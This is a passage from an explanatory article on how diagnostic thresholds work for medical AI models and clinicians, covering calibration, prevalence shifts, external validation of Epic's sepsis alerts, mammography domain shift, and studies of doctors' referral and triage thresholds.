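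This kind of overconfidence does more damage when the threshold is low. If a clinic sets the threshold at one third, the model flags only patients whose true risk is at least 44%. The minimum true risk is 32% with a threshold of 10%, and 27% with a threshold of 5%. A clinic that chose 5% because it considered a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm would in effect be treating a miss as less than three times as bad.

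Real models can underestimate risk too, as ADNEX did for women with predicted risks between 31% and 50%. But Flores and colleagues point out that a model with wrong probabilities can still support good decisions if patients' scores fall on the same side of the threshold as their actual risks. In the osteoarthritis example, the overconfident model gives the lowest-risk group a probability of about 0.5% instead of 15%. This large error doesn't change the decision, because both numbers are below the threshold of one third. The error in the middle group does change the decision, but recalibrating the probabilities could correct it, because the model still ranks the three groups in the right order.

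The AUC does not reveal such errors. Flores and colleagues examined a model that predicts death in hospital, using a small public sample of intensive-care records. The model had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly wrong for African American patients and nearly accurate for white patients. The sample was too small to support conclusions about the full database.

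### A disease that has become more common

A model can also give the wrong probabilities because it has moved to a place where the disease is more or less common. Bayes' rule shows how to correct for this. For a patient with a given set of findings,

odds of disease = odds of the prevalence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common those findings are in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose that the disease looks the same in both places, and so does its absence. The likelihood ratio then stays the same and only the prevalence changes. If the prevalence was *π*₀ where the model was developed and is *π* where it is now in use, then

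correct odds = model's odds × [*π* / (1 − *π*)] / [*π*₀ / (1 − *π*₀)]

Suppose a model developed at a prevalence of 2% is used in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. The odds of disease rise from 1 to 49 to 1 to 9, so correcting the model's odds means multiplying them by 49/9, or about 5.4. A patient whose findings are equally common in sick and healthy people has a true risk of 10% in this clinic, but the uncorrected model gives her a risk of 2%. With a threshold of 5%, the clinic does not flag her, although her true risk is twice the threshold.

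The clinic flags only patients whose true risk is above about 22%, because a score of 5% now corresponds to that risk. To flag patients at a true risk of 5%, it could correct the probabilities or lower the threshold on the uncorrected score to about 1%.

The change in prevalence does not alter the threshold's sensitivity, because sensitivity depends only on the scores of people who have the disease, and those scores have not changed. The number of missed cases still rises because more people have the disease. The table shows the results per 1,000 patients, assuming a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

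| | 2% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 100 |
| Misses | 4 | 20 |
| False alarms | 98 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 47% |
| Risk of disease in unflagged patients | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Misses rise fivefold. A hospital that checked only the sensitivity would not notice the rise, and one that checked what share of its alarms were correct would think the system had improved. Some of the 20 misses would happen at any reasonable threshold, but others are avoidable, because a threshold that was sensible at 2% prevalence is too high now that the disease is more common.

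A fixed threshold can just as easily cause extra false alarms as extra misses. Flores and colleagues note that developers often deliberately train medical models on data in which the disease is more common than in practice. Without a correction, those models would tend to produce too many false alarms.

The correction also assumes that only the prevalence has changed. Suppose a disease is more common in a second town only because its residents are older, and the model already takes age into account. The older patients' scores then already reflect their higher risk, and multiplying their odds would count their age twice. Flores and colleagues distinguish two situations. In one, the disease produces the findings, and the findings look the same wherever the disease occurs. In the other, the findings help to predict the disease, and patients with the same findings have the same risk everywhere.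 The formula above applies only to the first.

### Sepsis alerts in new hospitals

If patients differ from those used to set the threshold, people with the disease may score lower, and sensitivity falls because fewer of them reach the threshold. Researchers have studied this with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

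Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Researchers who examined nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan found an AUC of only 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic replied, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. A low threshold could explain many false alarms but not the missed patients, because the same model would have missed at least as many with a higher threshold.

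Different patients are only part of the explanation. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores from patients whose clinicians had acted before the alert. They therefore tested the model on a harder task as well as at a new hospital.

Other hospitals also had poor results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, which used Epic's recommended threshold of 6. Of the 5,433 visits in which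 patients had sepsis, 3,180 (59%) produced no alert. Sepsis developed within six hours after an alert in only 550 (about 10%). The study's reported six-hour sensitivity of 14.7% leaves out the patients with sepsis whose alerts came at other times.

Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that their patients, most of whom were Hispanic or Black and poorer than average, differed from the patients Epic used to develop the model. The researchers could not test this because they did not have the original patients' scores.

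Clinicians may still catch a disease when the alert doesn't fire. Ostermayer and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, so someone had already suspected an infection in every case. Such studies can show that the alert failed to help, but they leave out patients whom both the alert and the clinicians missed, because those patients are not recorded as having sepsis.

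### The same score in different hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It performed better than the first version at every site. They also calculated the threshold score each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

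| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

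At Michigan, 40% of the patients with sepsis never reached a score of 14 before the sepsis began. Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed even more of them, and Emory would have had more false alarms if it had used Michigan's threshold. A difference in prevalence alone cannot explain the gap between the two thresholds, because it would not change the threshold that gives 60% sensitivity. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay. All four systems had also retrained the model, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing in each.

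These figures exclude patients whose sepsis began before a usable score was available, because the model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. With them included, a threshold of 14 would have given a warning in only about 42% of cases.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. At that threshold, the model missed 399 of 1,049 sepsis cases, and about six in seven of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

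The results differed greatly with age. Among patients under 34, the threshold caught 35% of sepsis cases and had a specificity of 99%. Among those over 69, it caught 67% and had a specificity of 68%. Yet the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in the younger group, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.75. A lower threshold for younger patients would probably have caught more of their sepsis cases without causing too many false alarms. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the 35% figure is uncertain, but the gap between the two groups is large.

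Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied a version that another Massachusetts hospital group had trained on its own patients. At a threshold of only 9, it caught 82% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 19%. The same 198,494 visits included 5,832 cases of sepsis under one common definition and 2,366 under another. A hospital that changes its definition therefore changes its number of missed cases, even with the same model and threshold.

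Epic told TechTarget that the meta-analysis mostly covered studies of its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can adapt to local differences. The later studies support the claim that the second version is better, but they also show why a hospital should not copy another hospital's threshold, even for the same product.

### From digital mammograms to film

Imaging equipment can also change scores. In *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification*, Ali, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained models on two sets of images, digital mammograms and scanned X-ray films, to tell benign from malignant breast lesions. At the threshold of 0.5 used throughout the study, a model trained only on digital images found 89% of the malignant lesions in new digital images but only 61% of those on film.

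The AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52, barely better than chance. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the model would find more cancers only by flagging nearly every lesion. On film, 39% of the lesions were malignant. When the researchers lowered the threshold far enough to find 90% of the cancers, 39% of the flagged lesions were malignant, the same share as if they had picked lesions at random.

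The change in equipment could also cause many false alarms rather than many misses, even at the same threshold of 0.5. The researchers trained another model on both sets by federated learning, in which each site trains on its own images and shares only the resulting model. On film, this model found 86% of the malignant lesions, but only 42% of the lesions it flagged were malignant. By these figures, it flagged about 80% of all the film lesions.

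In some of the experiments, the threshold was more clearly the problem. One model with a different design, also trained on both sets, had an AUC of 0.90 on digital images but found only about 1% of the malignant lesions at a threshold of 0.5. The malignant lesions usually scored higher than the benign ones, but almost all scored below 0.5. With a threshold low enough to find 90% of the malignant lesions, about 27% of the flagged lesions were malignant, compared with 12% of all the digital lesions. Most flagged lesions were still false alarms, but this model allowed a real choice between misses and false alarms, unlike the first model on film.

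Ali and colleagues advise against using a single threshold at different sites. They tested research models on cropped images of known lesions, not commercial products on whole mammograms. The film and digital image sets also differed in more than equipment. In the digital set, "malignant" meant that radiologists had rated the lesion as suspicious, and malignant lesions were much less common than in the film set. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a screening clinic bought a new scanner.

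Film is also uncommon now in wealthy countries' screening programmes, and a hospital could hardly miss a switch to or from it. Smaller changes are harder to notice. Some monitoring systems raise an alarm when an image's features are far from those of the training images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that slight differences in how a machine takes an image can make a model less accurate without setting off such an alarm.

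## Do clinicians become more cautious when a miss would be worse?

The contrast between cautious clinicians and AI that ignores the harm of its errors comes from *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019), which lists "insensitivity to impact" among the safety problems of medical AI. Its example compares dermatologists with a model that classified images of skin. Both had trouble telling benign moles from melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, but the dermatologists would "err on the side of caution" and diagnose too many cancers. They did not do this with milder conditions. Challen and colleagues think this caution makes doctors look less accurate but is critical for safety, and that AI has to replicate it.

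### Two dermatologists and 180 images

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues compared a model with dermatologists in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017). Their observation about caution comes from a small preliminary test in which two dermatologists each sorted 180 images into nine groups of skin disease, with 20 images per group. They note that the model and the dermatologists often confused moles with melanomas, and that the dermatologists leaned towards melanoma.

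Each dermatologist therefore saw only 20 melanomas and 20 moles. A dermatologist who mistook 6 of the moles for melanoma would have an error rate of 30% on moles, but with so few images the long-run rate could be anything from about 12% to 54%. Dermatologists had also labelled the images, sometimes without a biopsy, so some of the "over-diagnosed" moles may really have been melanomas. Melanomas were as common as moles in this set, although they are much rarer in a clinic. A dermatologist who noticed this would have had good reason to suspect melanoma more often, regardless of how harmful a miss would be.

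The result is compatible with caution, but it can't show that dermatologists in general lower their threshold for dangerous diseases. The two doctors were only naming a disease, not deciding what to do with a patient.

Esteva and colleagues also ran a larger test with biopsy-proven images, in which at least 21 dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient. For melanoma, 22 dermatologists judged photographs of 33 melanomas and 97 moles. Each dermatologist's answers were plotted as one point on an ROC plot, and the model's results as a curve covering all its possible thresholds. Most of the dermatologists' points were below the curve, so the model could have matched their specificity with a higher sensitivity. The test could not show whether the model or the dermatologists were more cautious, because the model's caution depends on which threshold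 someone chooses.

The researchers also asked the dermatologists separately whether the lesion was malignant or benign. A cautious doctor would biopsy some lesions that she thinks are probably benign, so the difference between the two sets of answers could have measured caution directly. Esteva and colleagues used both sets only to compare the doctors with the model. The two papers explain where the contrast came from, but experiments that measure clinicians' thresholds provide better evidence about clinicians.

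### Changing the stakes

The clearest test keeps the probability of disease constant and changes the harm of missing it. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) came close to this with a web survey of 41 people, nearly all practising physicians. They read three cases of possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and three in which acute myeloid leukaemia (a blood cancer) might return. The balance between the benefit and harm of treatment differed from case to case, but the probability of an embolism was 50% in all three embolism cases.

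| Share of participants who would treat | Benefit low relative to harm | Intermediate | Benefit high relative to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulmonary embolism | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Leukaemia | 20% | 66% | 88% |

The participants were more cautious when a miss would be worse, which is the direction decision theory recommends. The embolism cases are stronger evidence of this than the leukaemia cases, which gave no figure for the risk of relapse, so the participants may have guessed different risks.

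However, the doctors' thresholds were still not the right ones. Treatment was the better choice in all six cases according to the formula, and the researchers had given the doctors advice based on it. When treatment was relatively harmful, 61% still declined to treat the embolism and 80% declined to treat the leukaemia. Their caution about the harm of treating made them more willing to leave a dangerous disease untreated.

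Comparisons between diseases give less consistent results. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) analysed questionnaires from 287 general practitioners (GPs) in Switzerland and the United States. Each GP received four short descriptions of patients with possible appendicitis or streptococcal throat infection, and chose whether to treat only the symptoms, investigate further or start treatment. The researchers defined a threshold as the probability of disease at which half the GPs would act.

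GPs began testing for appendicitis at a probability of 52% and for the throat infection at 16%, even though an untreated appendix can burst and most sore throats get better. De Alencastro and colleagues think the likely reason is that a throat infection has a quick, cheap test, whereas appendicitis requires an ultrasound or CT scan that a GP has to arrange. This is compatible with the threshold model, since a less burdensome test is worth doing at a lower probability, but it contradicts the simple idea that the more dangerous disease always gets the lower threshold.

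The threshold for starting treatment did fall when the disease was more severe. It was 69% for appendicitis and 88% for the throat infection. But the 88% combines a threshold of 61% among American GPs with one of 100% among Swiss GPs, whose guidelines recommended a rapid test even when infection was likely.

The 52% figure is also too high to take literally. The researchers calculated the probability of appendicitis from hospital studies, where the disease is more common than in general practice, and even their lowest-risk patients had a calculated probability of almost 40%. The GPs' own estimates were usually lower. In 318 cases they put the chance of appendicitis below 50%, but they still investigated or treated in 124 of them. Their thresholds were therefore lower when measured by their own estimates than by the researchers' calculations.

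### Referring patients with possible cancer

In England, GPs can refer a patient with suspected cancer to be seen by a specialist within two weeks. The national guideline sets the threshold for this urgent referral at a 3% risk of cancer. A GP might fail to refer a patient above 3% because she misjudges the risk, or because she wants more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing repeated yes-or-no decisions, separates these two explanations. It uses the share of patients needing referral whom the GP refers (*S*) and the share of the others whom she also refers (*F*):

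- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*S*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*S*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the GP tells the two groups apart better. A criterion of zero means she has no bias for or against referring, a positive one means she needs more evidence to refer, and a negative one means she needs less.

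*Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to possible lung cancer. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney, 2020) repeated it for colorectal cancer. In both studies, half the patients described were above the guideline's threshold.

| | Lung cancer | Colorectal cancer |
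| --- | --- | --- |
| GPs | 216 | 252 |
| Patients described to each GP | 44 | 48 |
| Urgent referrals among patients above the threshold | 46% | 74% |
| Urgent referrals among patients below it | 23% | 46% |
| Average *d′* | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average *c* | 0.50 | −0.29 |

The GPs in the two studies were about equally good at recognising who needed referral, but they were much more willing to refer for colorectal cancer than for lung cancer. Lung cancer is deadlier, so severity alone doesn't explain the difference.

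Differences in risk do not explain much of the gap in referrals either. In the lung cancer study, GPs could ask for a chest X-ray, which was normal in all but two cases. The researchers assumed that a normal X-ray multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.45. They therefore set the threshold at a risk of 6.43% before the X-ray, which corresponds to 3% after it. With the same correction, the median risk of patients below the threshold was about 1.4% for lung cancer and 1.3% for colorectal cancer. GPs urgently referred 23% of these patients in the lung cancer study and 46% in the colorectal cancer study.

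The GPs' comments suggest that another reason is that they often had not thought of lung cancer. A doctor can't apply a low threshold to a disease she hasn't considered, however dangerous it is. Three of the five patients whom GPs most often failed to refer were breathless. GPs usually attributed the breathlessness to a chronic lung disease or a heart condition, and mentioned cancer as a possibility only 11% of the time. By contrast, when GPs wrongly referred low-risk patients who had lost weight, cancer was their working diagnosis in 98% of cases.

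Readiness to refer is also partly a personal trait. Among the 165 GPs who took part in both studies, those who were readier to refer for one cancer tended to be readier to refer for the other (correlation 0.39). Their discrimination was not correlated across the two cancers (0.01). Female GPs were somewhat readier to refer than male GPs in both studies. In the colorectal study, stress from uncertainty did not account for this difference.

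In a third study, *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (2025), Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues gave 200 GPs descriptions of nine patients whose risk of colorectal cancer ranged from 1% to 40%. The GPs rated how likely they were to refer each patient, saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, and could then change their answer. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 100 how bad it was to miss a cancer and how bad it was to refer someone unnecessarily.

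Nearly all the GPs rated a miss as worse, typically by 65 points. Those who saw a larger gap between the two errors were more likely to refer, even after the researchers adjusted for how risky each GP thought the patient was. But the effect was small. A gap 50 points larger went with an increase of about 0.2 on a five-step referral scale, compared with 0.8 for each step up the four risk categories. The algorithm's estimates slightly reduced referrals overall, and there was no clear sign that they weakened the influence of the GPs' values.

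The researchers also asked the GPs how many unnecessary referrals would be acceptable to find one cancer. The median answer was 33, which implies that about 3% of referred patients would have cancer. The guideline also uses 3%, but as the minimum risk for referring each patient, not the average among those referred. The GPs' answers did not predict whom they would refer, and 34 of the 200 said they would accept 90 or more unnecessary referrals. Doctors may not have a usable estimate of how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary referral, even if they consistently think it is worse.

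This study compares doctors with one another. It shows that GPs who consider a miss more serious are more willing to refer, but not that a given GP becomes more cautious when the disease is worse. The GPs also rated the seriousness of a miss after making their decisions, so some may have chosen ratings that fitted those decisions.

### Doctors who keep injured patients

Emergency doctors can have high thresholds even when a miss is dangerous. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* (Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues, 2012) studied 168 American doctors at hospitals without a major trauma centre. Each doctor read 30 cases based on real patients. In half of the cases, the injuries were serious enough that guidelines recommended transfer to a trauma centre, where such patients are more likely to survive.

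The guidelines are very cautious. Under them, doctors should transfer 95% of seriously injured patients, even if half of all the patients they transfer turn out to have minor injuries. Only two of the 168 doctors met both targets. The typical doctor under-triaged 80% of the seriously injured patients, meaning that these patients were not transferred promptly. On average, the doctors had only a weak ability to recognise which patients met the guidelines for transfer, and they also leaned towards keeping patients.

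Some of the reasons had little to do with the patient's injuries. In their comments, participants said they resented guidelines and disliked giving up control of a patient's care. Doctors at hospitals not affiliated with a trauma centre had higher thresholds, and Mohan and colleagues suggest that these hospitals may discourage transfers because they lose revenue from them. In this study too, men had higher thresholds than women.

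Written cases are an imperfect guide to how any of these doctors behave with real patients. They remove time pressure, and the trauma cases included far more serious injuries than an emergency department would see. But the doctors knew they were in a study and were recruited at a national professional meeting, which should, if anything, have made them follow the guidelines more closely.

### Harm, regret and lawsuits

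Decision theory, anticipated regret and fear of litigation are competing explanations of what changes a doctor's threshold. All three fit the same threshold formula, but they differ in the kind of harm the doctor is weighing.

In the standard version, expected utility, the harms are those that patients suffer. In the regret version, they are the regret the doctor expects to feel after a mistake. A doctor who would regret failing to treat a sick patient three times as much as treating a healthy one has a threshold of 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. A doctor who fears a lawsuit also considers the harm to herself. If this fear makes a miss feel 19 times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine times, her threshold falls from 10% to 5%, although the harm to the patient is the same.

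In their 2014 survey, Djulbegovic and colleagues measured regret by asking participants to mark on two scales how much they would regret each error. The median ratio was 3.18 for the intermediate embolism case, which implies a threshold of 24%, and 0.98 when treatment was relatively harmful, which implies a threshold of about 50%. Since the probability of an embolism was also 50%, the regret model predicts that participants would split, and 39% of them chose to treat. For the intermediate case, individual ratios ranged from 0.75 to 49.5, which implies thresholds from 57% down to 2%.

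The survey also tested a model that combines the two approaches. It draws on dual-process theories, in which people decide through a mixture of fast intuition and slow analysis. The model starts from the expected-utility threshold, then lowers it for doctors who would regret failing to treat more than treating unnecessarily, and raises it for those who feel the reverse. The further a doctor's regret-based threshold is from the expected-utility one, the more weight the model gives to intuition.

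Across the 246 decisions, the expected-utility threshold correctly predicted 68%, the regret threshold 76% and the combined model 85%. The combined model was likely to fit best because it uses more information about each doctor. The results come from 41 participants and two diseases, so they are modest evidence that both feelings about errors and calculations influence decisions.

Doctors aren't always wrong when they disagree with the formula. In their later paper, Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that part of the mismatch may come from calculations that count a harm twice, as in the blood clot example, or that ignore patients' preferences.

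There is less evidence about litigation. De Alencastro and colleagues found that American GPs began investigating appendicitis at a slightly lower probability than Swiss GPs, 48% compared with 54%. They mention the risk of lawsuits as a possible reason, along with local culture, patients' expectations, payment for tests and easier access to scans, but did not test these explanations. In their 2025 study, Kostopoulou and colleagues asked GPs to rate benefits and harms to themselves or their practice. These ratings had no detectable effect on referral, while perceived benefit to patients had the largest effect of the values measured. A statistical check could not distinguish between self-interest having no effect and having a small one. The researchers also note that hypothetical patients may not provoke the worries that real ones do, and British GPs' worries about lawsuits may differ from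 those of American doctors.

How doctors weigh harms also seems to matter. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) worked with 95 postgraduate students, most of them qualified doctors. In groups, the students listed and discussed every harm of acting unnecessarily and of failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among these harms. The threshold was the share of points given to the harms of acting unnecessarily. Some groups also said what they would do for a series of described patients, and the researchers calculated a second threshold from their answers.

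| Decision | Threshold from weighing harms | Threshold from described patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat for drug-resistant tuberculosis | 50–53% | 36% |
| Isolate a person who may have COVID-19, early in the pandemic | 43% | 24% |

The students were more willing to act when they considered a patient than when they discussed harms in the abstract. Their COVID-19 thresholds imply that, when judging patients, they treated failing to isolate an infected person as about three times as bad as isolating someone unnecessarily, but only 1.3 times as bad when weighing the harms. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the principle "first do no harm" may carry more weight in a group discussion. They also noticed that some students gave great weight to unlikely deaths. The pilot was small, with only 15 students in the COVID-19 exercise, but it suggests that the threshold doctors choose could depend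 on how their hospital asks them.

### Gut feelings

GPs sometimes act on a suspicion that they can't fully explain. Researchers define the alarming kind of gut feeling as unease about a possible bad outcome without specific signs of one. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 12 studies of such feelings. Typical triggers were weight loss, a change in a patient's colour or manner, or a visit from someone who rarely came. Many GPs first felt that the patient was unwell, without having cancer in mind.

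In four studies that the review combined, the odds of cancer were about four times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling, though the results varied a great deal between studies. Across the studies, 6.3% of patients with a recorded gut feeling had cancer, compared with 1.7% of the others. The feeling therefore reflects information about the patient's probability of cancer, so a GP who investigates because of it is not just applying a lower threshold.

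This may also be why experience seems to help in some studies but not others. In one Dutch study in the review, when GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients had cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. But in the lung cancer study by Kostopoulou and colleagues, the most experienced group was the worst at recognising which patients needed referral. The GPs in that study had only a few lines of text to work from and did not see a patient.

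*Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings for Cancer and Serious Diseases*, a Spanish study of 155 GPs and 1,487 patients, found that GPs felt alarmed in 22% of consultations. At two months, the alarm had a sensitivity of 59% for cancer, so GPs had not felt alarmed about roughly four in ten of the patients with cancer.

GPs can also find it hard to act on a gut feeling. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 GPs in Oxfordshire for *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* and noted that gut feelings guide decisions but do not count as a legitimate reason for a cancer referral. In the earlier review, some GPs left the feeling out of their referral letters or chose tests that did not need a specialist's approval. In Denmark, by contrast, GPs can give a gut feeling as a reason for referring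 a patient through a route for vague symptoms.

### More choices than referring or reassuring

Clinicians can be cautious in ways other than lowering their threshold. The GPs in the review by Friedemann Smith and colleagues responded to a gut feeling by going back over the patient's story and looking beyond the most likely explanation. In a Norwegian study, they investigated 90% of patients when they had a gut feeling and 31% when they did not. In a Danish study, they were about two and a half times as likely to refer patients when they had a gut feeling, and slightly more likely to book another appointment. When they did not refer, some told patients to come back if the symptoms didn't improve, which doctors call safety-netting.

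Asking another question can change the estimated probability of disease before the doctor decides whether to refer, and planning a follow-up can reduce the harm of a missed diagnosis. If a doctor refers a patient with cancer when she returns in two weeks, her referral is delayed by two weeks, but if she is reassured and sent home with no follow-up, the delay may be many months. Referring at the first visit therefore has less benefit when follow-up is reliable, and a higher threshold for immediate referral can be reasonable. The same threshold would be more dangerous in a system that discharges everyone below it.

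Cheap tests are useful too, but a normal result can reassure a GP too much. All four GPs in the first pilot of the lung cancer study asked for a chest X-ray every time, so the researchers made one available. By their figures, a patient with a 5% risk of lung cancer would still have a 2.3% risk, or about one in 43, after a normal X-ray. That is just below the threshold for urgent referral, so a GP who followed the guideline would not make an urgent referral unless something else worried her.

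Doctors can also ask a colleague. Sixteen of the doctors in Mohan and colleagues' trauma study transferred nobody but consulted specialists at their own hospital about every case. But a second opinion does not necessarily make a decision more cautious. Jacobs and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors are less likely to act on a doubtful case after conferring with others.

Extra caution can delay treatment. The most common reason for under-triage in the trauma study was that doctors ordered more scans before transferring the patient. In about half of the under-triaged cases, the doctor had correctly recognised that the patient needed a trauma centre. One case described a person who had fallen about 15 feet from a balcony and seemed to be having seizures. A participant would have given medication, inserted a breathing tube and arranged a transfer, but only after a CT scan of the head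 and neck. Mohan and colleagues counted this as an error because the scan would not have changed the decision to transfer and would have taken time the patient needed.

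## Does clinicians' caution find more disease, and at what cost?

A clinician who acts on weak suspicion finds more disease than she would if she waited for stronger evidence. She won't necessarily find more than a colleague or a model with a higher threshold, because they may have more diagnostic skill, the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, which the studies of cancer referral measured as *d′*. Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, whereas better skill can reduce both.

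### Flagging more and missing more

In an invented example, two doctors each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. Doctor B is less skilled than doctor A and uses a low threshold. The last column shows what would happen if B had to flag as few patients as A.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor B with a higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients flagged | 135 | 260 | 135 |
| Pneumonia cases missed | 10 | 20 | 40 |
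| False alarms | 45 | 180 | 75 |
| Total harm, if a miss equals 7 false alarms | 115 | 320 | 355 |

Doctor B flags almost twice as many patients as doctor A and still misses twice as many cases. B needs better information about the patients, but B's low threshold is sensible. It leads B to flag 125 more patients than a higher threshold would, and 20 of them (16%) have pneumonia. If missing a case is seven times as bad as a false alarm, it is right to flag patients whose risk is above 12.5%.

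The pattern was similar in *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature*, where three radiologists judged 604 lymph nodes on MRI scans of people with rectal cancer. Of the 306 malignant nodes, the junior radiologist found 112 and the senior found 120. The junior raised 47 false alarms and the senior 15. The difference of eight malignant nodes could be chance, but the difference in false alarms is less likely to be. The third radiologist, whose experience was between theirs, found 169 malignant nodes and raised 85 false alarms. This reader had a lower AUC than the senior (0.63 compared with 0.67) but found far more cancer because of a lower threshold for calling a node malignant.

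### Pneumonia in veterans' hospitals

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, looked for the same pattern in 4.7 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. The X-rays usually went to whichever of the 3,199 radiologists was on duty, so radiologists working at the same place and time saw similar patients. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days.

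A patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile for diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. The chance of leaving with undiagnosed pneumonia was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile for misses and 1.8% with one at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, which would not happen if they had differed only in their thresholds. The pattern was even stronger at the 44 sites where there was no evidence from patients' ages that some radiologists were seeing a different mix of people.

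Chan and colleagues then estimated each radiologist's skill and how much worse each treated a miss than a false alarm. On average, radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad, which implies a threshold of 13%. For most, the ratio was between 5.6 and 7.9. Skill varied more. The correlation between a radiologist's impression of the X-ray and the patient's true condition was 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 at the 90th.

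By these estimates, about 51 of every 1,000 patients who might have pneumonia have it. If two radiologists both diagnose pneumonia when the risk is above 13%, the less skilled one would diagnose about 118 of those patients and miss about 15 cases, while the more skilled one would diagnose about 95 and miss about 5. The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more people because she rules out pneumonia less firmly, which leaves more patients above the threshold.

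The researchers estimated that giving all radiologists the same skill would remove 78% of the variation in misses, while having them all weigh misses against false alarms in the same way would have no significant effect on it. They also simulated a single cutoff for how suspicious an X-ray must look to the radiologist. Even the best such cutoff did more harm than letting radiologists choose their own, because it reduced false alarms but increased misses. Cutoffs adjusted to each radiologist's skill brought only a small gain, and hospitals often don't know how skilled each radiologist is, according to *The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research for general readers. Combining the impressions of two radiologists did much better, closing 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, although the simulation assumed that their errors were independent.

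This is evidence against making doctors of unequal skill use the same cutoff on their own impressions. It does not show that a fixed threshold is wrong for an AI model, which reads every image with the same skill, unless the model is less accurate in some hospitals than in others. It also does not show that a miss is 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers could not observe false alarms directly, because after a patient takes antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia. They inferred the ratio from radiologists' behaviour and an assumption about how radiologists' impressions vary. The finding that radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more does not depend on that assumption.

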